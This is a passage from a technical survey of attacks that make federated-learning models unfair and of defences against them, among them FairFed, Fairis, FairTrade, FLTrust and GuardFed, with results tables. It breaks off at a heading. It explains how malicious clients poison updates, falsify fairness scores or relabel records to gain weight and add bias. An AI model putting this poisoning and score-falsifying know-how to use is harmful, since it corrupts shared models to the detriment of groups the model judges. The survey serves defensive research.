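Kasyap and colleagues tested their attack on the Adult census dataset, where the model predicts whether a person has a high income. They divided the data at random among ten clients and trained a small neural network for 50 rounds. The table gives the demographic parity gap and the accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Server's method | Gap, no attack | Gap, one malicious client | Gap, two malicious clients | Accuracy with none, one and two (%) |
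|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 | 70.8, 72.4, 71.3 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 | 67.0, 72.6, 71.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 69.6, 71.7, 72.4 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 | 72.4, 72.0, 72.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 | 71.7, 71.9, 71.7 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 | 70.8, 72.3, 71.4 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 70.8, 70.0, 69.7 |

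One malicious client raised the demographic parity gap under every method, and accuracy never fell by more than about a percentage point. The attack targeted demographic parity, but it also raised the equalised odds gap, from 0.298 to 0.369 under FedAvg.

The robust rules limited the bias that the attack added. The gap rose by 0.072 under FedAvg but by only 0.039 under the trimmed mean, 0.031 under multi-Krum and 0.021 under the median. The robust rules did not reduce the large gap that existed before the attack.

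Krum had the largest rise, 0.116, but this is hard to interpret because its gap without an attack was unusually low and its gap with one attacker was almost the same as multi-Krum's. Kasyap and colleagues also found that DYN-OPT, a general poisoning attack, produced a larger gap under Krum than their own attack did (0.408 compared with 0.383). Their explanation is that Krum keeps only one client's model and does not pick the one their attack produces. If that is right, the malicious client is very unlikely to have caused the rise.

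FairFed, which sets clients' weights by the fairness scores they report, gave almost the same results as FedAvg with or without an attack. Kasyap and colleagues attribute this to the random division of the data, which gives all clients similar scores and therefore similar weights. By contrast, TERM, another fair method, did much more damage than plain averaging under label poisoning.

The accuracy figures are also a weak test of whether the model remained useful. Adult has three negative cases for every positive one, so a model that always answers "no" is right 75 per cent of the time and has a gap of zero. Every model in the table is less accurate than that. Badar, Sikdar and colleagues (2024), in *FairTrade*, recommend balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.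 Kasyap and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy.

### Why FairTrade may have held up better

In FairTrade, every client trains with a penalty on unfairness. In simplified form, an honest client minimises $l(w) + \zeta M(w)$, where $\zeta$ is the strength of the penalty. Clients also report their balanced accuracy and their gap between groups. Each round, the server searches for values of $\zeta$ and the learning rate that give a good compromise between high balanced accuracy and a small gap.

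Honest clients under FairTrade therefore push against bias, whereas under FedAvg they only train for accuracy. If ten clients hold similar data and count equally, averaging roughly minimises the mean of their objectives. With one attacker, that mean is

$$l(w) + (0.9\,\zeta - 0.1\,\lambda)\,M(w).$$

The combined objective favours a larger gap only if the attacker sets $\lambda$ above $9\zeta$. With two attackers, the threshold falls to $4\zeta$. Below the threshold, the objective still favours a smaller gap, but less strongly, which could explain the small gaps in the table. Another explanation is that the server may have raised $\zeta$ as the reported gap grew. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

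Under FairTrade, the attack raised the gap by 0.029 with one malicious client and by 0.064 with two, compared with 0.021 and 0.038 under the median. FairTrade still ended with a far smaller gap than any other method, mainly because it started at only 0.020. Trivedi and colleagues call it the strongest published baseline against this kind of attack.

A small gap is of little use if the model gives everyone the same answer. In Badar and colleagues' own tests on Adult, with ten honest clients, FairTrade had a balanced accuracy of 78.1 per cent and a gap of 0.014, while FedAvg had a balanced accuracy of 78.5 per cent and a gap of 0.428. FairFed's gap was less than 0.001, but its balanced accuracy was 50.2 per cent, about the same as a constant answer would get. Kasyap and colleagues' FairFed model had a gap of 0.368 without an attack, so the two teams probably used different versions or settings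 of FairFed.

FairTrade also relies on clients to report their scores honestly. The server receives only the weighted sum of the scores, so it cannot check any one client's report. Each score can range from −1 to 1. If one of ten equally weighted clients falsely reported −1, it could lower the server's estimate by 0.1 or more, enough to hide FairTrade's entire gap under attack. Kasyap and colleagues test a malicious client that alters its training, but report no test in which it also lies about its score.

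### The rise of "up to 90 per cent"

Kasyap and colleagues' headline result is that one malicious client can increase bias by up to 90 per cent. The figure comes from the KDD dataset, on which FairTrade's gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions rose from 0.001 to 0.010, an increase of nine people per thousand.

Kasyap and colleagues also calculate the percentage in an unusual way, dividing the increase by the gap after the attack. This gives 90 per cent (0.009 divided by 0.010), whereas the more common method of dividing by the starting gap would give 900 per cent. Their formula can never reach 100 per cent, however severe the attack. For FairFed's rise from 0.368 to 0.442 on Adult, it gives 16.7 per cent instead of about 20 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues repeat the 90 and 16.7 per cent figures.

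Absolute gaps are easier to interpret. The table shows them without an attack and with one malicious client, with each dataset divided at random.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FairTrade |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.371 → 0.443 | 0.020 → 0.049 |
| Law | 0.003 → 0.042 | 0.010 → 0.046 |
| KDD | 0.150 → 0.186 | 0.001 → 0.010 |
| Default | 0.108 → 0.129 | 0.005 → 0.016 |
| Bank | 0.099 → 0.108 | 0.008 → 0.029 |

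Outside Adult, malicious clients making up a tenth of the total raised the gap by between 0.009 and 0.039, a real but modest effect. On Bank, the gap rose more than twice as much under FairTrade as under FedAvg, although the final gap was much smaller under FairTrade. On Law, FairTrade gave no advantage. Kasyap and colleagues also ran tests with 50 clients, one or two of them malicious, but the paper does not give the results, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could do with only 2 per cent of the clients.

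### When the attack becomes visible

The largest gaps appeared when Kasyap and colleagues split the Adult dataset by a personal attribute, so that clients held different kinds of data. Under FedAvg, the gap rose from 0.314 to 0.591 with one malicious client and to 0.986 with two. A gap of 0.986 means the model gives a favourable prediction to almost everyone in one group and almost no one in the other.

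But this attack also visibly lowered accuracy, from 72.3 per cent to 59.6 with one malicious client and 50.3 with two. Krum, multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FairFed all ended with gaps of about 0.95 or more and accuracy between 48 and 52 per cent. A server with even a small labelled test set would notice a fall of 20 points or more.

FairTrade's gap reached only 0.085 with two attackers, but its accuracy fell from 75.3 to 57.8 per cent, so the gap alone would make the defence look more successful than it was. Multi-Krum did fairly well with one attacker. Its gap rose from 0.329 to 0.371, and its accuracy fell by four points.

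### EAB-FL

*Un-Fair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) described a backdoor attack on fairness that increased a model's demographic parity gap by up to 30 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) presented a fairness attack developed specifically for federated learning.

Kasyap and colleagues' attack changes the training objective for the whole model. EAB-FL instead makes most of its changes in parts of the model that matter little for the group the attacker wants to leave unharmed, and these changes worsen predictions for the other group. It also penalises distance from the update the client would have sent if it were honest, which makes the attack harder to detect.

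Meerza and Liu measured demographic parity, equal opportunity and accuracy on Adult and two face-photograph datasets. On Adult, they used race as the sensitive attribute, and each participating client had a 20 per cent chance of being malicious. The table gives their Adult results for FedAvg and three fair methods, including FedFB, which adjusts how often each group appears in the training batches.

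| Server's method | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.27 → 0.44 | 83 → 80 |
| q-FFL | 0.24 → 0.38 | 82 → 79 |
| FairFed | 0.19 → 0.30 | 80 → 78 |
| FedFB | 0.19 → 0.33 | 79 → 75 |

On both sets of photographs, every fair method had a larger gap under attack than FedAvg (plain averaging) had without an attack. But each fair method had a smaller gap than FedAvg under the same attack.

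On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the attack raised the parity gap under FedAvg from 0.21 to 0.43 and lowered accuracy from 91 to 88 per cent. Krum sometimes rejected the malicious updates on this dataset, but the equal opportunity gap still exceeded 0.3 in most cases, compared with 0.23 under FedAvg without an attack. Five attacks designed to reduce accuracy cut it to between 49 and 55 per cent, while the parity gap reached at most 0.31.

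Stronger versions of EAB-FL quickly became easy to notice because they reduced accuracy. The attacker chooses how much of its data to use for creating bias. On Adult, raising this share from 40 to 50 per cent cut accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent and left the parity gap at 0.44. On CelebA, the same change reduced accuracy by 12 points and raised the gap only from 0.43 to 0.48.

When Kasyap and colleagues tested EAB-FL with one malicious client in ten, the parity gap under FedAvg stayed at 0.371. Meerza and Liu had used about three malicious clients among 16 in each round, and their data were very uneven. Uneven data probably explains only part of the difference, since EAB-FL still produced a gap of 0.34 on CelebA when the data were nearly even. Meerza and Liu also compare a group's rate of favourable predictions with the overall rate, not with the other group's rate, so the two papers' parity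 gaps are not directly comparable.

### Rance and Svoboda's attacks

Rance and Svoboda (2023) tested a much cruder attack in *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 3, 10 or 30 clients, one of them malicious. The attacker aimed for a model that recognised only two of the ten classes. The attacker predicted the honest clients' updates and adjusted its own to cancel them out.

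The experiment compared accuracy on the favoured classes with accuracy on the others, so the result concerns kinds of images, not demographic groups. With ten clients and an attack from the first round, accuracy fell from 94 to 78 per cent on the favoured classes and from 90 per cent to almost zero on the other eight. Overall accuracy fell from 91.0 to 15.7 per cent. The results with 3 and 30 clients were similar. This shows that one client can destroy a model's performance on chosen kinds of data, but not that it can do so unnoticed. A later paper, *GuardFed* (2025), presents an attack that deliberately harms both accuracy and fairness.

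A follow-up, Rance and Svoboda's *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025), came closer to a hidden attack. It used census records and ten clients, one of which tried to reduce accuracy on records labelled female. Overall accuracy fell from 84.8 to 81.6 per cent, while the difference in accuracy between the targeted records and the others grew by 53 points. Overall accuracy could fall so little only if the targeted records were a small part of the test data, which would limit their effect on the total, or if accuracy on the other records rose. If accuracy on the other records had stayed the same, the targeted records would have made up only about 6 per cent of the test data.

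Robust rules largely stopped this attack. With Krum, the difference in accuracy shrank by 1.7 points, and with the trimmed mean it grew by only 1.8. An update that has to cancel out nine honest ones is usually large, so these rules can detect it, whereas EAB-FL and PFAttack keep their changes small. On CIFAR-10, the difference grew by only about 6 points with the same two rules, but overall accuracy still fell from about 92 to 63 per cent.

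As in the earlier tests, robust rules can harm honest clients with unusual data. Rance and Svoboda constructed a small example with no attackers in which Krum and the trimmed mean both cut accuracy on one such client's data from 100 to 50 per cent.

They then tried measuring how each update would affect the model's fairness and rejecting those that would make it much worse. On CIFAR-10, this limited the growth in the accuracy difference to 0.34 points. This check tests directly for the harm that ordinary checks miss, but judges each update by its immediate effect. An honest client with new kinds of data may make the model less fair for a few rounds before making it fairer. In a second constructed example, the check rejected such a client, and accuracy on its data fell from 100 to 75 per cent.

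## Weighting clients by the fairness scores they report: FairFed and Fairis

Ordinary checks can miss attacks on group fairness, so a server could instead use fairness scores reported by clients to decide how much weight each client gets. FairFed compares each client's score with the score for all clients' data together, while Fairis uses the client's score alone. Either rule can reduce a biased client's influence, but only if that client reports its score truthfully.

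### How FairFed sets the weights

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) builds on clients that already try to remove bias from their own training, for example by giving some samples more weight. These local corrections can fail when clients' data differ, because each client corrects only for the imbalance in its own data. FairFed keeps the local corrections and adds a rule for combining the results.

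In each round, every client measures the current global model's equal opportunity gap on its own data. Call this score $F_k$. The clients also send the server what it needs to calculate $F_{\text{global}}$, the gap over all their data together, and the server broadcasts the result. Each client then works out how far its own score is from the global one, and its weight changes as follows:

$$d_k = \lvert F_{\text{global}} - F_k \rvert, \qquad v_k^{\text{new}} = v_k^{\text{old}} + \beta\,(d_{\text{mean}} - d_k).$$

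Here $v_k$ is the client's weight, $d_{\text{mean}}$ is the average distance over all $K$ clients, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Training starts with FedAvg's weights, and at $\beta = 0$ they never change. Clients with above-average distances lose weight, and those with below-average distances gain it. If a client has data on only one group, it has no gap to measure, so FairFed uses the distance between its accuracy and the average accuracy instead.

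Suppose three clients of equal size have scores of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.85, and the global score is their average, 0.43. Their distances from it are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.42, which average 0.28. At $\beta = 1$, the biased client's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.19 in one round and to 0.05 in the next. If the scores stayed the same, a third round would make the weight negative, and implementations usually set negative weights to zero.

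FairFed runs all these exchanges through secure aggregation, so the server sees only totals. Each client calculates its own weight and multiplies its model by that weight before sending it.

With honest clients, FairFed helped most when the clients' data differed. Ezzeldin and colleagues divided the Adult census data very unevenly among clients and measured a gap of 0.174 under FedAvg, 0.065 with local reweighting, and 0.017 with FairFed added to the same reweighting. Accuracy fell only half a percentage point below FedAvg's. When the clients' data were nearly identical, FairFed and local reweighting gave almost the same gap, 0.013 and 0.014. On census records divided by state among 51 clients, reweighting alone slightly increased the gap, from 0.062 to 0.066, and FairFed reduced it to 0.050.

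FairFed's weighting is not enough on its own. In one test on the Adult dataset, at least 40 per cent of clients had to correct their own training for bias before FairFed did better than plain averaging in which every client did so. FairFed also gave no protection against Kasyap and colleagues' attack when clients' data were similar.

### Matching the global score

FairFed gives more weight to clients whose scores are closer to the global score, even when other clients are fairer. Suppose two honest clients have scores of 0.10 and 0.34, a malicious client has a score of 0.22, and the global score is again the average, 0.22. Both honest clients are 0.12 away from the global score, and the malicious client matches it exactly. At $\beta = 1$, the malicious client's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.41, while the weights of the fairest client and the least fair client both fall from 0.33 to 0.29.

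Trivedi and colleagues, who published Fairis in August 2026, proved that this holds in general. A client that matches the global score gains $\beta$ times the average distance in every round. The total weight stays the same, so that client's share rises as long as some other client's score differs from the global score. In a calculation with honest scores fixed at 0.10 and 0.85 and negative weights set to zero, a matching client's share reached 55 per cent after one round and 100 per cent after four.

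To test the attack, Trivedi and colleagues had a malicious client train its model towards the last global score and report the resulting gap truthfully. The attack proved self-limiting because the global score includes the attacker's own, so repeated matching moves the attacker's score to the average of the honest clients' scores, weighted by size. If the honest clients are perfectly fair, the attacker can match them only by becoming fair too.

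This happened on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. The attacker's weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349, but its model's gap on separate test data was only 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it tried to be as biased as possible. On two larger datasets, where honest clients were less fair, the attacker kept more of its bias but did not match the global score within 16 rounds. The flaw is real, but this way of exploiting it achieved very little.

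The version of FairFed in these tests also differs from the original. Trivedi and colleagues score each client's own trained model and average the clients' scores to get the global score. In the original design, Ezzeldin and colleagues score the shared model on each client's data and calculate the global gap exactly, so a client can't change its score directly by training its own model differently. It would have to alter the data it tests the shared model on or report a false score.

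Clients can easily lie in the original design because the server announces the global score before they calculate their distances. A client can claim a distance of zero, or ignore the formula and report any weight. If the other clients' weights add up to 1 and a malicious client reports 100, it supplies 99 per cent of the new model. The server would see an implausible total, but secure aggregation would hide which client caused it.

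### The Fairis rule

Fairis removes the comparison with other clients. Each client reports the absolute equal opportunity gap of its own trained model on its own data, a number $F_k$ between 0 and 1, and the server sets the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1 .$$

*Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records* (2023) had already proposed rewarding low scores by giving more weight to clients that were consistently fairer and larger. Trivedi and colleagues added an analysis of what a malicious client can do under such a rule.

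If the scores are again 0.22, 0.22 and 0.85 and $\eta = 1.01$, subtracting each score from $\eta$ gives 0.79, 0.79 and 0.16, which add up to 1.74. The biased client gets 0.16/1.74, or about 9 per cent of the weight, and the other two get 45 per cent each. A larger $\eta$ penalises the biased client less. At $\eta = 1.32$ that client would get 18 per cent, and as $\eta$ grows without limit all three weights approach one third. Trivedi and colleagues recommend keeping $\eta$ at or below $(K+1)/K$, which is 1.33 for three clients and 1.1 for ten.

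They proved three properties:

- **Monotone weight reduction.** If the other scores stay fixed, a client's weight falls whenever its own score rises. Writing $x = \eta - F_k$ and $S$ for the sum of the other clients' terms, the weight is $x/(x+S)$, which shrinks as $x$ shrinks.
- **Demographic participation.** Every client keeps a positive weight, because $\eta$ is greater than 1 and no score exceeds 1.
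- **Non-gamesmanship.** A client with a positive score can't get the weight it would have with a score of zero. This follows from the first property, and there is no global score for the client to match.

The second property protects honest clients that hold most of the data on a minority. FairFed can cut such a client's weight to zero, which removes its data from training. The protection is weak in practice, because a client with a weight of 0.005 contributes almost nothing. The first property extends to groups of attackers, whose combined weight falls as any member's score rises. One author also checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

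### Why the server must also clip updates

Without clipping, a client with a small weight can still move the global model any distance by sending a long enough update. If the client with 9 per cent of the weight makes its update ten times longer, it moves the model as far as an ordinary update with 92 per cent of the weight would. Fairis therefore clips any update longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. The attacker can then move the model by at most $\omega_0 C$ in a round, where $\omega_0$ is its weight, and this limit falls as the bias it reports rises.

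Trivedi and colleagues set $C$ so that 90 per cent of honest updates in a trial run fell below it. In the main experiments, the limit shortened 9 to 31 per cent of honest updates, depending on the rule and dataset. The trial run contained no attacker, which a working server can't guarantee. The server also has to see each client's update to clip it, and standard secure aggregation prevents that.

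Fairis ignores how much data each client has. A variant, Fairis-N, multiplies each term by the client's sample count and keeps all three properties, but it again relies on a number that clients can falsify. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) examines clients that exaggerate their sample counts to gain weight under FedAvg. It proposes that the server check each count against another quantity the client sends, whose usual distribution the server has learned beforehand.

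### Tests with one malicious client in three

Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis on German Credit, on 30,000 records of credit card customers in Taiwan, and on Adult. Each test had three clients, one of them malicious. The attacker minimised its ordinary loss minus twice the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, much as in Kasyap and colleagues' attack. The clients shared only the first two of their model's four layers, so the attacker could affect honest clients only through those layers. The researchers did not repeat the attack with fully shared models.

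The table gives the attacker's weight and the honest clients' average equal opportunity gap on separate test data, with $\beta = 1$ for FairFed and $\eta = 1.01$ for Fairis. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Rule | Attacker's weight: German | Taiwan | Adult | Honest clients' gap: German | Taiwan | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.395 | 0.210 | 0.303 | 0.378 | 0.485 | 0.519 |
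| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.420 | 0.542 | 0.479 |
| FairFed | 0.380 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.356 | 0.466 | 0.499 |
| Fairis | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.183 | 0.386 | 0.409 | 0.510 |

Fairis gave the attacker far less weight than FedAvg did on all three datasets. FairFed gave the attacker slightly less weight than Fairis did on Adult and excluded it completely on Taiwan, but barely reduced its weight on German.

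In the German result, the scores clearly separated the attacker from the honest clients but were almost useless for judging how fair the honest models were. With three clients and $\eta = 1.01$, the attacker's weight can be 0.005 only if its score is about 1 and both honest scores are about 0. Trivedi and colleagues explain that clients with so few records memorise them, so honest models appear perfectly fair on their own data. On the test data, the honest clients' gap was 0.386.

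Honest clients gained much less than the attacker lost. On Taiwan, their gap fell from 0.485 under FedAvg to 0.409 under Fairis. On Adult, it fell only from 0.519 to 0.510, and equal weighting, which uses no fairness information, gave a smaller gap, 0.479. On German, the paper's text reports a fall from 0.390 to 0.364, but its table, used here, shows a slight rise. With three runs and differences this small, neither version is strong evidence.

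The Taiwan result also shows that giving an attacker less weight does not necessarily make the outcome fairer. FairFed gave the attacker no weight and Fairis gave it 5 per cent, yet honest clients had the larger gap under FairFed. Honest clients' data can produce a biased model, and changing the weights among them can matter as much as removing the attacker.

Fairis can also widen the gap when no client is malicious. With ten honest clients, its average gap on Taiwan was 0.467, compared with 0.426 under FedAvg and 0.382 under FairFed. On Adult, it was 0.251, compared with 0.209 under FedAvg and 0.173 under FairFed. Results varied widely between clients and runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but these tests give no reason to prefer Fairis for reducing bias that no attack caused.

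### Attackers that stay close to normal accuracy

The attacker in those tests was easy to notice from its accuracy, which differed by 8 to 25 percentage points, depending on the rule and dataset, from that of the same client in a run without an attack. Trivedi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with weaker attacks. Each cell below gives the attacker's weight under Fairis, followed by the difference in its accuracy in percentage points. Equal weighting would give the attacker a weight of 0.333.

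| Attack strength | German | Taiwan | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.324 (4.0) | 0.268 (1.2) | 0.343 (5.7) |
| 0.5 | 0.224 (6.3) | 0.198 (0.5) | 0.335 (18.3) |
| 1 | 0.118 (7.0) | 0.152 (3.8) | 0.336 (23.8) |
| 2 | 0.005 (14.5) | 0.048 (11.1) | 0.183 (20.1) |

Trivedi and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if the difference is at most 5 points. On Taiwan, three of the four attacks are stealthy, and Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 20 to 54 per cent compared with equal weighting. On German, only the weakest attack is stealthy, and Fairis cut the attacker's weight by just 3 per cent, although that attack also added little bias. On Adult, none of the attacks is stealthy, and Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than a third of the weight under the three weaker ones.

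The formula explains the Adult result. A client gets more than an equal share of the weight whenever its score is below the average, and the honest clients on Adult also had large fairness gaps. If two honest clients score 0.5 and an attacker scores 0.4, the attacker gets 37 per cent of the weight. Fairis therefore works best against an attacker that is much less fair than everyone else. A rule that compares clients with the population, such as FairFed's, can adapt to a population that is already unfair, but an attacker can try to match the population's score. Trivedi and colleagues leave open how a rule could adapt in this way without giving attackers a score to match.

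### False scores and false labels

All these results assume that the attacker reports its score truthfully. In the worked example, a client whose true score is 0.85 gets 9 per cent of the weight. If it reports 0.22 instead, it gets a third, the same as each honest client. If it reports zero, it gets 39 per cent, more than either of them. The three properties still hold, but only for the reported score, which no longer depends on the client's model.

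Trivedi and colleagues call this assumption the sharpest limitation of their work. It requires an unusual attacker who deliberately trains a biased model and then accurately reports how biased it is. The assumption is more plausible if the attacker has corrupted a bank's training data but can't change the software that calculates the score.

Even then, the score can be wrong, because the equal opportunity gap depends on the labels. Suppose a bank has 50 good borrowers in each of two groups, and an attacker relabels 40 of those in the first group as defaulters. A model that fits these records perfectly approves the 10 remaining good borrowers in the first group and all 50 in the second. According to the labels, it approves every good borrower in both groups, so the software correctly calculates a gap of zero, and Fairis would give this bank the highest weight available. The model actually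 approves 20 per cent of good borrowers in the first group and 100 per cent in the second, a gap of 0.80.

### When every client looks fair and the whole is not

Accurate scores from honest clients can also mislead the server. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, give an example with two university departments as clients. One has 90 female and 10 male applicants and admits 20 per cent of each group. The other has 10 female and 90 male applicants and admits 80 per cent of each group. Neither department has a gap in admission rates, but the university as a whole admits 26 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men, an example of Simpson's paradox.

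Trivedi and colleagues proved that every client's equal opportunity gap can be zero while the pooled gap is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Suppose the good borrowers at one bank are 99 women and one man, and those at a second bank are one woman and 99 men. If the model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second, each bank has a gap of zero. Across both banks, it approves 1 per cent of these women and 99 per cent of these men. Fairis would give each bank a perfect score and half of the weight.

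FairFed's original design does detect this problem. Each client $k$ sends the server its component of the pooled gap,

$$m_k = \frac{a_k}{N_0} - \frac{b_k}{N_1},$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of good borrowers the model approves at that client in each group, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the total numbers of good borrowers in each group across all clients. With women as the first group, the first bank sends 0 and the second sends $0.01 - 0.99 = -0.98$, so the server learns the true gap. The weighting rule then does nothing about it. Both banks have a local score of zero, so both are equally far from the global score, and their weights stay the same.

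Wang and colleagues proved that local scores are informative when clients have a similar mix of groups. If the ratio of women to men at every client is within 10 per cent of the overall ratio, the pooled demographic parity gap is at most 0.1 more than the largest local gap. In the university example, the ratios are so different that the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that a model can also be fair overall but unfair at individual clients, because their biases cancel out.

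Wang and colleagues' own method, FedGFT, has clients train with a penalty on the pooled gap, which the server calculates from components like those above. This addresses the mismatch directly, but the server still relies on clients to report the components. In the banking example, if the first bank sent 0.98 instead of 0, the calculated gap would be zero and the penalty would disappear.

### What a verified score would require

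Signing the scores would not help, because a signature proves who sent a score but not that the score is correct. Trivedi and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a client prove it calculated its score correctly without revealing its data. For Fairis, the proof would have to cover the whole calculation and show that the client scored the same model it sent to the server. Otherwise, the client could send a biased model and prove the fairness of a different one.

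Existing systems do parts of this. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), clients prove how closely their models match a benchmark model, a measure that requires no test data. In *ZKP-FedEval*, by Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), clients prove that their loss is below a threshold, which took under half a second per client on handwritten digits. But the working version proves only that a number is below the threshold, not that the client calculated that number from the model and its data, so a client could submit a false loss with a valid proof.

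More complete proofs take longer to produce. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a bound on a model's unfairness from its parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset. For a model with 47 million parameters, one proof took 343 seconds. A client that had to produce such a proof in each of 500 rounds would need about 48 hours for the proofs alone, which may be acceptable for a bank but hardly for a phone.

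A correct calculation can still use bad data, as the bank with 40 false labels shows. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in schemes for certifying finished models, where a company that knows the audit data in advance can build a model that is fair on those data and unfair elsewhere. Its remedy is to draw fresh audit data and ask for a proof only after the company has committed to a model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) takes a related approach and also checks fairness on the queries that users send after deployment. In federated learning, the server lacks fresh data from a client's own population.

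The server could measure fairness itself on a separate dataset instead of asking clients for scores. *Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (Mehrabi, de Lichy and colleagues, 2022) proposed this and listed several possible sources of data. Old records may be out of date, public data may not resemble the clients' populations, and clients who donate samples give up some privacy. Clients could also test one another's models on their own data, but a malicious client could then give its competitors false scores.

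## Checking clients against data held by the server: GuardFed

If clients can lie about their scores, the server can test their models itself on data it trusts. GuardFed does this for accuracy and group fairness together. The GuardFed paper also tries the simpler approach of running an existing defence against attacks on fairness, then one against attacks on accuracy.

### How FLTrust uses trusted data

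Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argued that the median, Krum and similar rules fail because they only compare clients with one another, and any client could be malicious. FLTrust gives the server a small, clean dataset of its own, usually with 100 labelled examples. In each round, the server trains the current global model on these examples, as a client would, and obtains its own update $g_0$. It then gives client $i$'s update $g_i$ the trust score

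$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An update that points away from the server's gets a trust score of 0. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a long update. It then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

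Cao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Without an attack, plain averaging was 84 per cent accurate and FLTrust 82 per cent. Under the five attacks tested, FLTrust stayed at or above 80 per cent, while the trimmed mean fell as low as 28 per cent and the median as low as 18 per cent. The server's trusted data were too few to replace the clients, since on handwritten digits a model trained on the server's 100 examples alone was 79 per cent accurate, compared with 95 per cent for FLTrust.

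### FairGuard, the hybrid and the combined attack

FLTrust does not measure fairness. FairGuard (Sheng, Yang and Bao, 2025) is a defence against attackers who swap the sensitive attribute in their training records, for example by recording women as men. According to *GuardFed*, the server runs the clients' models on randomly generated data and clusters the clients by the results to find those that harm fairness. In the hybrid defence, FairGuard selects the clients that may take part and FLTrust then sets their weights.

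The GuardFed paper tests these defences against an attack that swaps sensitive attributes to harm fairness and alters updates to harm accuracy. In the synchronous version, every malicious client does both, and in the split version, some do one and some do the other.

The main experiment used COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. The researchers compared African-American defendants with everyone else. The server drew 20 of 100 clients in each round, and 20 per cent of clients were malicious. In every method, clients also reweighted their own data to reduce bias. The table shows results on heterogeneous data, with accuracy in per cent and the equal opportunity gap in brackets.

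| Method | No attack | Swapped attributes only | Accuracy attack only | Split attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.5 (0.152) | 64.9 (0.409) | 53.3 (0.021) | 54.6 (0.034) |
| FairFed | 66.3 (0.066) | 61.7 (0.330) | 50.0 (0.000) | 53.5 (0.076) |
| Median | 65.7 (0.194) | 65.4 (0.139) | 65.4 (0.262) | 65.3 (0.258) |
| FLTrust | 64.6 (0.200) | 63.6 (0.196) | 64.6 (0.240) | 63.2 (0.217) |
| FairGuard | 65.5 (0.144) | 65.3 (0.116) | 50.4 (0.020) | 54.3 (0.040) |
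| Hybrid | 64.2 (0.167) | 63.8 (0.154) | 64.8 (0.280) | 63.7 (0.239) |
| GuardFed | 66.1 (0.047) | 65.2 (0.004) | 65.6 (0.055) | 65.8 (0.055) |

The paper defines its measure as the equal opportunity gap but calls it "equalized odds" when it presents the results, so the exact formula behind these numbers is uncertain.

### Why a gap of zero can mean nothing

FairFed, which weights clients by the fairness scores they report, has the smallest gap in the table, zero under the accuracy attack. Its accuracy in that test was 50.0 per cent. When clients held similar data, it had the same accuracy and gap under the accuracy attack and both versions of the combined attack.

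As on Adult, a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, and one that guesses at random has almost none. FairFed's models probably gave everyone the same answer, since random guesses would rarely produce a gap of exactly zero four times. The GuardFed paper therefore disregards a method's gap unless its accuracy is above 60 per cent on COMPAS or 80 per cent on Adult. FedAvg, FairFed and FairGuard did not meet this standard under the split attack, so their small gaps are not evidence of fairness.

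### What went wrong with the hybrid

The hybrid defence kept FLTrust's protection of accuracy under the split attack, scoring 63.7 per cent, but lost FairGuard's protection of fairness. Its fairness gap was 0.239, more than four times GuardFed's.

FairGuard and FLTrust both reduce the influence of suspicious clients, so this result does not come from the usual conflict, in which robust rules remove the unusual models that fair rules favour.

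The results without an attack suggest that much of the hybrid's unfairness came instead from the defence itself. When every client was honest, the hybrid had a gap of 0.167, slightly more than FedAvg's. On Adult with heterogeneous data, its gap was 0.267 without an attack and 0.250 under the split attack, while FedAvg's was 0.055 without an attack. FLTrust alone had a gap of 0.248 on Adult with honest clients. One possible reason is that FLTrust favours updates that resemble one trained on a small sample, and that sample may serve one group better than the other.

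This experiment tested only one pair of defences, applied in one order. It shows that two defences that each work against their own attack can fail when combined, but other combinations might do better.

### How GuardFed scores a client

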